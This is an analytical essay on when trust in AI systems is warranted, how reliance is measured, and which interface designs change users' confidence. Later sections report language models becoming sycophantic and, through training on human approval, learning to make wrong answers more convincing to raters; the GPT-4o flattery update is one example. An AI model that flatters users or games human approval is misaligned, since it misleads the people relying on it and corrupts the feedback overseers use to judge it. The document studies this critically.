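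Trust can also be justified without being warranted. Ferrario and Loi compare this to a Gettier case, in which a well-supported belief is true only by luck. Such trust may be quite common with software, although they think it has little practical interest. Hospital staff might read a sound evaluation of last year's version of a diagnostic program and install this year's version, which happens to be just as accurate. Their belief that the new version is accurate would be reasonable and true, but they would have believed the same thing if it had been worse.

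The causal definition does not apply to trust in a system's developer, which Jacovi and colleagues treat as trust between people. This looks like a large gap, since Manzini and colleagues emphasise developers' motives. Writing a contract about the system can close part of the gap. For example, a user of the travel assistant that favours airlines paying for access could trust it to recommend flights regardless of who has paid. Researchers could then test whether her trust falls when the payments begin to affect the recommendations.

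### Why calibrated trust may be unwarranted

Many researchers treat warranted trust as the same thing as calibrated trust, which is trust whose level matches the system's trustworthiness. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) collects several such definitions. Miller writes that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, but also sets out a two-by-two table in which any trust in a trustworthy system counts as warranted, whatever its cause.

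With the polished interface, volunteers accepted 85% of answers from a chatbot that was right 90% of the time. Their trust nearly matched the chatbot's accuracy but was unwarranted, because the accuracy did not cause it. Trust can also respond to accuracy and still be at the wrong level. Another user might accept 50% of the answers at first and 20% after the chatbot's accuracy is cut, which is far too low both times. As Ferrario and Loi point out, a causal link does not justify any particular level of trust.

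Calibration can be interpreted strictly, so that trust must match trustworthiness at every level. Even this would not guarantee that the trust is warranted. For example, a company's budget might shrink each year, so that its model and its interface deteriorate together. A user who looked only at the interface might lower her trust in step with the model's accuracy for years. If the company then spent its last money on the interface, her trust would rise even though the model had not improved.

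### When relying is worth the risk

Calibrated trust is not enough to determine what a person should do. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time and the decorator can't tell which answers are wrong, it would be strange for her to accept nine answers in ten. She should accept all of them if 90% accuracy is good enough for her purposes, and none if it isn't.

Whether it is good enough depends on the stakes. Let p be the chance that an answer is right, B the benefit of relying on a right answer and L the loss from relying on a wrong one, both compared with not relying on the chatbot. On average, relying gains her pB − (1 − p)L. This is greater than zero when pB is greater than L − pL, so she should rely when

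p > L / (B + L).

Suppose the decorator would otherwise pay an accountant £100 for a correct answer, and a wrong figure from the chatbot would leave her £300 worse off than paying him. Her threshold for relying on the chatbot is then 300/400, or 75%. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, relying on it gains her an average of £90 − £30, or £60. If its accuracy is cut to 60%, relying on it loses her an average of £120 − £60, or £60. A user of the polished interface would keep accepting answers after the cut, without noticing that accuracy had fallen below her threshold.

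If a wrong figure would instead leave her £1,900 worse off, her threshold rises to 95%, and the chatbot is not accurate enough even before the cut. So a system with the same accuracy can be trustworthy enough for one person's question but not for another's. Someone who could not afford to lose £300 should set a higher threshold than the formula gives, because the formula treats every pound as equally important.

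Whether trust is warranted depends on the system's accuracy on the question at hand. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time overall may be right only half the time about working from home. It also depends on what the user would do without the system. If the decorator would otherwise use her own answer, with the same benefit if it is right and the same loss if it is wrong, she should use whichever answer is more likely to be right, whatever the stakes.

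### Measuring reliance case by case

A person with some knowledge of the subject can try to follow the system when it is right and override it when it is wrong, which is what researchers usually mean by appropriate reliance. Lowering her trust across the board is a poor way to achieve this because, as Visser and colleagues argue, it reduces overtrust but also makes her reject more good advice. She needs to be able to recognise reasons not to rely on the system.

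To measure this, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have each participant answer a question alone, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer. Without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether the advice changed the participant's mind or matched her existing answer. They drop the cases where the first answer and the advice agree, since these don't show whether she relied on the AI or on her own judgment, and four outcomes remain. The counts in this table are invented.

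| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 3 |

Relative AI reliance is how often people who start with a wrong answer switch when the AI gives correct advice, here 12 out of 20 cases, or 60%. Relative self-reliance is how often people who start with the right answer keep it when the AI gives incorrect advice, here 7 out of 10, or 70%. Schemmer and colleagues report both figures because either is easy to maximise alone. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse.

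Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can mislead when read separately. In one condition of an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 100 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that gave no explanations. On average, they followed right advice 29.59% of the time (relative AI reliance) and resisted wrong advice 71.87% of the time (relative self-reliance). They therefore followed wrong advice 28.13% of the time, almost as often as right advice. They seem to have been reluctant to change their minds whatever the AI advised, although Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.87% as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice fairly well.

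Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, adapt the two measures to language models and add a ratio that shows this pattern. It divides the rate at which people follow right advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice, so a value of 1 means they follow both equally often. The ratio is 2 for the invented cases in the table and about 1.05 for the averages in the hotel experiment.

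Researchers have not settled on these measures. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, ten used an older one that looks only at the advice and the final answer, and two classified cases by whether the AI's influence did good or harm. The choice affects the results. If a person and an AI make the same mistake and the person keeps that answer, the older approach counts this as over-reliance, whereas Schemmer and colleagues exclude it.

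A different problem is that people can rely on an AI perfectly and still get poor results. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) imagines two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes with help from an AI whose explanations let them see exactly when it is right. Both accept its correct answers and reject its wrong ones, yet Avery's expected accuracy is 82% and Blake's is 55%. The difference must come from what they do after rejecting a wrong answer.

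Judging reliance by outcomes can also be unfair to the person. Suppose the decorator should rely on a chatbot only if it is right at least 75% of the time, and this one is right 90% of the time. If she relies on it and it makes an error, researchers will record over-reliance, even though she made the right decision and was unlucky. The paper recommends either grading a person's strategy rather than the outcome of each case, or measuring how well the person and the AI perform together.

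### Following too often, or at the wrong times

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition can label one experiment as both under-reliance and over-reliance. If people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to under-rely, because they would have done better by following it more. But most of their individual errors may come from accepting wrong advice, which counts as over-reliance.

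Guo and colleagues resolve this by defining reliance as the probability that a person takes the AI's recommendation when it differs from her own. They compare her results with those of an ideally rational person who has the same information and whose rate of reliance is the appropriate one. This separates the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom (reliance loss) from the loss from following it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss).

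Suppose a bookkeeper and an AI disagree about 100 yes-or-no questions, 60 simple and 40 complicated. The AI is right about 90% of the simple ones and 25% of the complicated ones, and the bookkeeper is right about the rest. Her possible scores are as follows:

- Always following the AI would give her 64 right answers, and always following her own judgement would give her 36. The better of these, 64, is the baseline.
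- A rational person would follow the AI on all 60 simple questions and none of the complicated ones, and get 54 + 30 = 84 right.
- The bookkeeper follows the AI on 50 simple questions and 20 complicated ones, and gets 66 right on average.
- If she still followed the AI 70 times but chose the best 70 cases, she would get 79 right.

The bookkeeper falls 18 answers short of the rational score. Five of those (84 − 79) are reliance loss, because she follows the AI 70 times instead of 60. The other 13 (79 − 66) are discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by 20, the number of answers by which the rational score exceeds the baseline, which gives 0.25 and 0.65. Telling her to trust the AI less would address only the smaller loss, so she would gain more by learning to recognise the complicated questions.

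Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they re-analysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on law-school admission questions. Bansal and colleagues had suspected over-reliance, and participants did follow the AI somewhat too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In an experiment on hotel reviews by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational person would have gained little from consulting the participants as well. That experiment could hardly have shown people and an AI outperforming the AI alone, whatever interface they used.

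When every case is different, as with free text, nobody can observe how often the AI is right in exactly the same situation, so Guo and colleagues can calculate only an upper and a lower bound on the rational score.

### What questionnaires measure

Most research on trust in AI uses none of these measures. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate that 89% of publications measuring trust in AI use questionnaires. They partly defend the practice, arguing that if trust is an attitude, asking people about it is reasonable, and studies that record only what people do don't really measure trust.

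How much people say they rely on an AI can differ from how much they actually do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's scores on a questionnaire about relying on an AI with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the AI less, so a low score may come from a careful user rather than a badly designed system.

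The most widely used trust questionnaire is a set of 12 statements that Jian and colleagues published in 2000 for automated systems in general. They treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. Scharowski and colleagues tested the questionnaire on 1,485 people who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI at work, and found that the answers fitted two separate scales better. This suggests that a person can trust and distrust a system at the same time, and that averaging all 12 answers into one score conceals this.

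Even a perfect questionnaire would not show whether trust was warranted. Miller argues that higher trust scores for a new interface mean nothing until researchers know how good the system is, because a good interface to a bad system should lower trust scores. Questionnaires can still be useful within the causal test. Researchers could give one to the volunteers before and after the secret cut in accuracy, and check whether the trust they report changes along with what they accept.

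### Decisions without a known right answer

Every measure so far requires somebody to know which answers are right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that for many of the decisions people now bring to AI, nobody does. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An app recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. She takes it, finds no trees to shelter her from the rain, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the app was calibrated with respect to the path's length, but that is little help in judging whether she decided well.

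Benk and Sokol borrow a distinction from decision theory. In a small-world problem, the options and possible outcomes are known or could be listed. In a large-world problem, some of them are unknowable, and the person may be unsure what she wants. They argue that calibration fits only small worlds because it requires a way to establish which answers are correct, a stable standard to judge them by, and a fixed set of options and goals. Advice can disturb the standard by changing what the user wants. The options are seldom fixed either. The hiker could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or called someone with more experience, and asking whether she should trust the app's choice of path omits these options.

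A better formal definition of calibration, such as Guo and colleagues', does not seem to answer Benk and Sokol's objection. They argue that this definition works because it takes the possible outcomes and their values as given, which is the assumption they are attacking. The bookkeeper's 13 lost answers, for example, are meaningful only because each question had a correct answer.

In another reply, *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can't fault people's decisions unless they gave those people enough information to know what a good decision would be. Researchers may still study vaguer situations, they say, but should present the results as descriptions of what people do. Benk and Sokol object that this stops researchers from judging the quality of decisions in the most interesting cases. They would judge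 a decision by how well it reflected the person's goals and whether she chose a sensible way of making it, though they admit that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success.

Hullman and colleagues have the stronger argument about measurement, because wanting a standard for large-world decisions does not supply one. But Benk and Sokol's warning matters when interpreting the results. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer, so a study of tax questions or hotel reviews is weak evidence about how people handle advice on leaving a job or a marriage.

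Many real decisions mix the two kinds of problem. If the decorator asks her chatbot whether to turn her business into a limited company, she can check the tax rates it quotes. But there is no correct answer to check for how much she values a simpler life with less paperwork, and she may only find out by talking it over. An accurate record on tax rates gives her reason to rely on the chatbot for the rates but not for the decision. An explicit contract would have helped the hiker in the same way, by making clear that the app was meant to find the shortest path and not to account for shelter.

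The objection applies less to the causal test than to calibration, because the causal test requires a worse version of the system, not a correct answer to every question. Researchers could load the hiking app with a map of the wrong valley. If no such change could reduce the hiker's trust, that trust would be unwarranted, whatever the best choice at the fork was.

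## What raises users' confidence and whether their reliance improves

Most experiments on trust in AI leave the system as it is and change what people see of it, for example by adding an explanation, a warning or a friendlier tone. Such a change may raise people's confidence, make their final answers more accurate, or help them tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones. Often only their confidence changes. If the decorator's chatbot added a paragraph of reasoning to each figure, she might accept more of its right figures but also more of its wrong ones, leaving her tax return no better.

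### Explanations

Visser and colleagues find mixed evidence that explaining an AI's output makes people trust it more, as researchers have often assumed. One possible reason for the mixed results is that an explanation can expose a fault users would otherwise have missed.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in earlier studies where explanations seemed to improve people's decisions, the AI was much better at the task than the people it advised. In Lai and Tan's experiment on hotel reviews, for example, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people agree with that AI more often would have raised their scores, even if it didn't help them judge its advice.

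Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer law-school admission questions, and ended up with about 100 in each condition. On the reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time, so participants could not earn the extra bonus for scoring above 90% by copying its answers.

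On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's recommendation and a confidence score were right 89% of the time, more often than either the AI alone or people without its help. Those who also saw an explanation showing which words had led to the recommendation were right 88% of the time. The difference could easily be chance, and explanations didn't significantly improve results on the other tasks either. For beer reviews and law-school questions, explanations improved people's answers when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, people who saw explanations were slightly better at resisting the AI's mistakes, perhaps because most of those mistakes were obvious and made people more careful.

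Bansal and colleagues also tried an adaptive design, which gave reasons for one answer when the AI was confident and for its two most likely answers when it was not. People agreed with the AI less when it was unsure, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. On the law-school questions, 63% of those who saw adaptive explanations written by an expert said the AI's help was useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only the confidence score. A company that chose between these versions by asking users which they preferred would have picked the explanations without a significant gain in accuracy.

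### Longer answers and stated certainty

People also judge a chatbot by how it writes. A language model assigns probabilities to possible pieces of text, and researchers can use these to calculate how confident it is in an answer. Users normally see only the words. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information about the model's confidence users miss as a result.

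In Steyvers and colleagues' first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with the model's ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers picked questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. The researchers scored people's estimates in two ways.

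Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose someone is 90% confident in 50 answers, of which 60% are right, and 60% confident in 50 others, of which 50% are right. Her confidence is off by 30 points in the first group and 10 in the second, so her calibration error is 20 points. Discrimination is the chance that she gives a higher confidence rating to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. A person can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If a model is right 55% of the time and she says "55%" about every answer, her calibration is perfect, but her ratings don't help her tell which answers to reject.

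People did worse than the models on both measures. The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with scores of 0.75 to 0.78, while people scored 0.59 or 0.60. On the exam questions, people mostly erred by being too confident. So the models' confidence contained information about their likely mistakes that people didn't get from the explanations.

The second experiment, with 179 people, varied the certainty and length of the explanations. They began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version included only the statement of certainty.

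People's confidence closely followed the stated certainty. It also rose with length, although the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was effectively the same with long explanations (0.54) as with the bare statement of certainty (0.57). Trusting an answer because it is long therefore seems to be a common mistake.

Stated certainty is more useful, provided it matches the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the cases in which participants happened to see cautious wording for a low-confidence answer or confident wording for a high-confidence one. In these cases, participants' confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. According to a UC Irvine announcement (2025), Steyvers believes developers could train models to explain themselves this way. The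 experiment suggests that such wording helps, but it did not train a model, so it doesn't show that one would use the wording reliably.

Matched wording did not make the participants' own answers to the exam questions more accurate. Across these experiments, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of the same cases. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it with a better one. Matched wording should help more when people can consult another source. If a chatbot told the decorator it was unsure about an allowance, she could look up the official guidance.

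### Showing where the model is unsure

An interface can also display a model's confidence directly. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three such displays and a no-display condition on 192 people, 48 in each condition. Each person decided on eight difficult medical questions after reading answers from a small version of GPT-4o, half of which were wrong. They could follow the links in an answer or search the web. One display gave a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another broke the answer into a diagram of supporting and opposing arguments, each with its own score. The third coloured words red, with darker shades for lower model confidence.

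| Display | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Score for each argument | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Coloured words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

The differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. Coloured words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers, so people followed the AI more without getting better at choosing when to follow it.

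None of the displays changed how confident people were in the AI's answers. But the single score and the argument scores lowered people's confidence in their own answers, from 4.25 on a five-point scale to 4.09 and 3.96. Since their accuracy was no lower, this may have been a small improvement. People who saw no display rated their confidence more than 80% of the way up the scale but got a third of the questions wrong. One participant reported checking carefully on the web and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right, the score expected from guessing.

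The argument scores also led people to check less. People who saw them searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who had no display, and clicked fewer links. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer without going elsewhere. The pattern of searches gives this some support, because these people searched about twice as often when the AI was wrong (34%) as when it was right (16%). The display seems to have directed their searches to roughly the right questions. But the scores came from the same model as the answers, and models are often overconfident when they are wrong, so someone who checks an answer only against its scores will miss any errors the scores don't reflect.

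Another weakness of coloured words is that they show how likely the model was to choose a word, which is different from how likely a claim is to be true. A model may give "large" and "big" similar, middling probabilities but give a wrong date a high one. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* points out that users need to understand this distinction to make sense of the colours, and few would guess it.

Colour can instead show an estimate of whether each phrase is factually accurate. *Highlight All the Phrases* (2025) compared several such designs in two experiments with 208 people. Participants preferred and trusted the design that coloured every phrase, and said it made answers easier to check than plain text did. However, these are only ratings, and Bansal's participants also gave good ratings to explanations that did not help them.

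Better displays cannot fully solve the problem, because they can only convey the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results on factual questions and finds that methods of measuring a model's confidence mostly score 0.70 to 0.85 on discrimination, close to what Steyvers and colleagues found. Scores in this range leave many errors mixed in with the right answers. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to cut its errors to 5%. A user who rejected every answer the model was unsure of would lose just as many right answers.

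### Admitting limitations

Another idea is to tell people about a system's weaknesses before they use it. Visser and colleagues describe this as one form of "trust dampening", along with showing examples of failures or the system's past performance.

Users' confidence rose in an experiment that Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. They showed 418 people in the UK 15 images of skin lesions. Each image came with an AI's melanoma score, a score for how reliable that prediction was likely to be, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. Before starting, one group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's prediction, even though the lesion was the same. This group's average trust in the individual predictions was 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.67 in the group that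 had received the least information.

The group that learned of the system's weakness had also seen examples of a confident and an unconfident prediction, so the experiment doesn't show that admitting a weakness raises trust by making a system look honest. A third group saw the same kind of examples without the warning, and its trust did not differ reliably from the warned group's. Perhaps any additional information about a system raises people's trust in it.

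Ventura and colleagues also compared people's ratings with six measures of the AI's performance. For trust in individual predictions, the group that knew of the weakness differed reliably from the least informed group on three of the six measures. The researchers had hypothesized that disclosing limitations calibrates trust best, and they call this partly confirmed. That seems generous, since the result depends on the measure.

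People's trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. Participants had little to learn from, because only the researchers knew which lesions were malignant. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had read beforehand. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust in the predictions and the AI's performance, while the introductory information explained about 3%. However, the 31% partly reflects differences in the AI's performance from one set to another. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings alone.

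People also gave nearly identical ratings for their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. Participants rated the predictions but never had to act on them, so the experiment does not show whether disclosure would have changed what they did.

### Warnings, hints and thinking first

Bo, Wan and Anderson's *To Rely or Not to Rely?* compared three ways of reducing overreliance, using their ratio of right to wrong advice followed, described earlier. They recruited 400 people to answer two difficult law-school questions and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers gave good and bad advice at random.

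Some people saw the plain advice. Others saw the same advice followed by a disclaimer reminding them to verify it, or with the model's less certain words highlighted. A final group saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so they had to work out what it recommended. These are the results for the law-school questions:

| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
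|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

All three interventions reduced reliance on wrong advice. With highlighting and the unstated answer, people also seem to have followed right advice less often, although those drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio. Participants who saw it seem to have lowered their trust mainly when the advice was wrong, which is surprising if, as Levy argues, people cannot lower their trust on request.

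The evidence that the disclaimer worked is weak, though. The p-value was 0.04 in an experiment that made a dozen such comparisons, and no intervention improved the ratio for the jars. People who saw the disclaimer were not significantly more accurate in their final answers than people who saw plain advice. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that appears under every answer. Chatbots already carry such messages, and their users still accept wrong answers.

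Leaving the answer unstated had clearer drawbacks. On the jar questions, people had to finish the calculation themselves, and many apparently decided it wasn't worth the effort. Relative to their time on the original question, they spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw the plain version. If any movement towards the advice counts as following it, they followed good advice 67% of the time, compared with 91% for the plain version. People also took longer to use advice with highlighting, and rated it less accurate, less helpful and less reassuring.

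Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their decisions. On the law-school questions, with all conditions combined, it rose more after a wrong choice about whether to rely on the AI than after a right one. The disclaimer group did better in one respect, as their confidence after switching to the AI's answer rose less if that answer was wrong.

Everybody in this experiment, including those shown the plain version, had to think before seeing the advice. Bo and colleagues note that this can reduce overreliance, so ordinary users, who usually ask the chatbot first, may rely on it more than these participants did. Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that people rely less on wrong AI advice when they are asked to commit to a judgement before seeing it.

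In an experiment published in 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs that made people think, such as having them decide before seeing the AI's recommendation or making them wait for it. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations with these designs than with ordinary explanations. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

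This is the most promising of the approaches tested, but also the one a company has the least commercial reason to adopt. A chatbot that asked the decorator for her own estimate before revealing its figure would annoy her every time, including the nine times in ten when its figure was right. It would help only if she could make a sensible estimate. People without expert knowledge score not far above chance on the questions Steyvers and colleagues used, so a first guess would have given them little to compare with the model's answer. Designers could limit the annoyance by reserving the extra step for questions where an error would be expensive.

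### Warmth and other human touches

Human-like habits such as saying "I", apologising and sympathising do not necessarily raise users' confidence in a chatbot. Villavicencio and colleagues mention an earlier finding that beginning an answer with "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on a model when it was wrong, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well. People may take a doubt more seriously when it seems to be someone's own. A human-like manner can therefore help users if it accurately conveys how likely the model's answer is to be right.

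A warm manner may have the opposite effect. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested whether developers can change a model's tone without affecting its answers. They rewrote the chatbots' replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping the content the same, then trained five models, from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer replies.

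The new versions made more mistakes. On average, errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The overall increase was 7.4 points, from error rates that had ranged between 4% and 35%. (The paper's summary speaks of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than these averages.)

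The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when a user's message expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 when it expressed admiration for the model. Warm models were also more sycophantic. For example, they were more likely to agree with a user who asked for the capital of France and said she thought it was London. Adding a false belief of this kind widened the gap to 11 points, and adding both a false belief and an emotion widened it to 12.1. So the warm models did worst with users who were both upset and mistaken, who probably most needed a correct answer.

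Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether the further training had damaged the models in some general way. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test, and refused harmful requests about as often. Two models trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style had error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than before. Instructing models to be warm, without any training, also raised errors, but by less and not as consistently. Warmth probably leads to more errors because the models learned from human writing, in which kind people soften unwelcome truths.

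The experiment measured the models, not their users, so it can't show that people trusted the warm versions more. If they did, the consequences would be worse than in the imaginary test of tax chatbots, where the polished interface stayed the same when accuracy fell. Here accuracy fell as warmth rose, so a user who took warmth as a sign of reliability would have trusted each model more after it became less reliable. She could not have learned of the problem from standard tests, because the warm models passed them.

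The training used models from 2024, and developers may since have found ways to make a chatbot both kind and accurate, which the results do not rule out. But the results show that a company that changes a chatbot's tone cannot assume earlier evidence of its accuracy still applies.

### Training on users' approval

The warm models only learned to imitate a style and were not rewarded for pleasing people. But many chatbots also learn directly from people's approval, which can teach them to seem right as well as to be right.

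The usual method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model writes several answers to the same question, and people say which they prefer or give each a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The developer trains a second model to predict these judgements. It then adjusts the chatbot, over many rounds, so that its answers get higher predicted scores. At no point does this process check whether an answer is true, except through the opinion of the person rating it. (Developers can add rewards that don't depend on opinion, for example by running a program to see if it works.)

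Let p be the share of answers that are right, R the share of right answers that users approve of, and W the share of wrong answers they approve of. The chatbot's overall approval rate is then

pR + (1 − p)W.

The developer wants training to raise p. But raising W also increases approval, and training has no way to prefer one to the other. Suppose a chatbot is right 70% of the time, and users approve of 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The following figures are invented:

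| Chatbot | Right answers | Approval of wrong answers | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 60% | 81% |
| Trained to be more accurate | 80% | 60% | 84% |
| Trained to be more convincing | 70% | 80% | 87% |

Making the wrong answers more convincing raises approval twice as much as making ten more answers in every hundred correct. It also means that later improvements in accuracy add less approval. Turning a wrong answer into a right one raises expected approval by R − W, which falls from 30 points to 10 once the wrong answers are more convincing, so another ten points of accuracy would add only one point of approval.

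Users can approve of wrong answers. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling the two apart. If such people rated answers, they would favor those with longer explanations.

In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers to programming problems and questions about long texts were correct. The researchers didn't ask the model to mislead anyone, but after training on human feedback it convinced people more often without getting better at the tasks. The share of its wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

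A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the standard evaluations and small trials with users looked good. The trials were poor evidence that the training had gone well because, like the new reward, they mainly measured users' approval, and a model trained to win approval can score well even if its training has gone wrong.

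Users may not object to milder flattery. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, sycophantic replies made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also rated these replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

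As Benk and Sokol explain, accuracy is hard to score without a reference answer, and a quarrel between friends has none. The causal test still applies. A model that endorses whoever is typing will do so regardless of which friend is at fault, so the trust it gains does not depend on how well it judges quarrels. If both friends consulted it, each would become more certain that the other should apologise.

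## When raising confidence is manipulation

Sycophantic models win people's confidence without anyone planning it. Companies also try to win it deliberately, using statistics, advertisements and friendly interfaces, and some of this is legitimate. For example, if the decorator's chatbot came with an honest error rate for self-employed people's tax returns, and reading it made her more confident, nobody would have wronged her.

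Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and with coercion, which leaves them no reasonable alternative. But some influences seem to be none of the three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of dressing up for a job interview, which shows the employer little about what the candidate is usually like but hardly counts as manipulation.

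Suppose the company behind the chatbot runs a trial in which the chatbot greets half its users by name. Those users accept 85% of its answers and the rest accept 80%, although the answers are equally accurate for both groups. The company then has the chatbot greet everyone by name. Whether this is manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting them. A manipulator can lie, but can also frame true information so that it triggers a bias. Susser and colleagues think nutrition labels are not manipulative, because they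 help shoppers to reflect. Putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, though it may still be justified.

By this definition, the greeting is probably manipulative. Users can see their names, but they don't know that being greeted by name makes them accept more answers, and the company is relying on that effect.

The definition doesn't easily cover manipulation that everyone can see, such as nagging and guilt trips. A chatbot that asked "Don't you trust me?" whenever the decorator opened the official guidance would hide nothing. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are usually failed attempts to hide a strategy, but nagging doesn't seem to depend on secrecy. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, adds the practical objection that if people stop being manipulated once they notice it, governments may find it easier to teach the public to notice than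 to restrain the manipulators.

### Leading people astray

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. The levers are set ideally when people believe what is true, attend to what is relevant, want to do what they think they have most reason to do, and feel emotions that suit the situation. Manipulating people means trying to move the levers away from these settings.

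This explains how someone can manipulate people with true statements. Iago misleads Othello largely with insinuations and red herrings. A charity can manipulate its donors by not telling them that most of their money goes on overheads, including large salaries. Similarly, a company could mislead the decorator by telling her, truthfully, how well its chatbot did on a medical exam.

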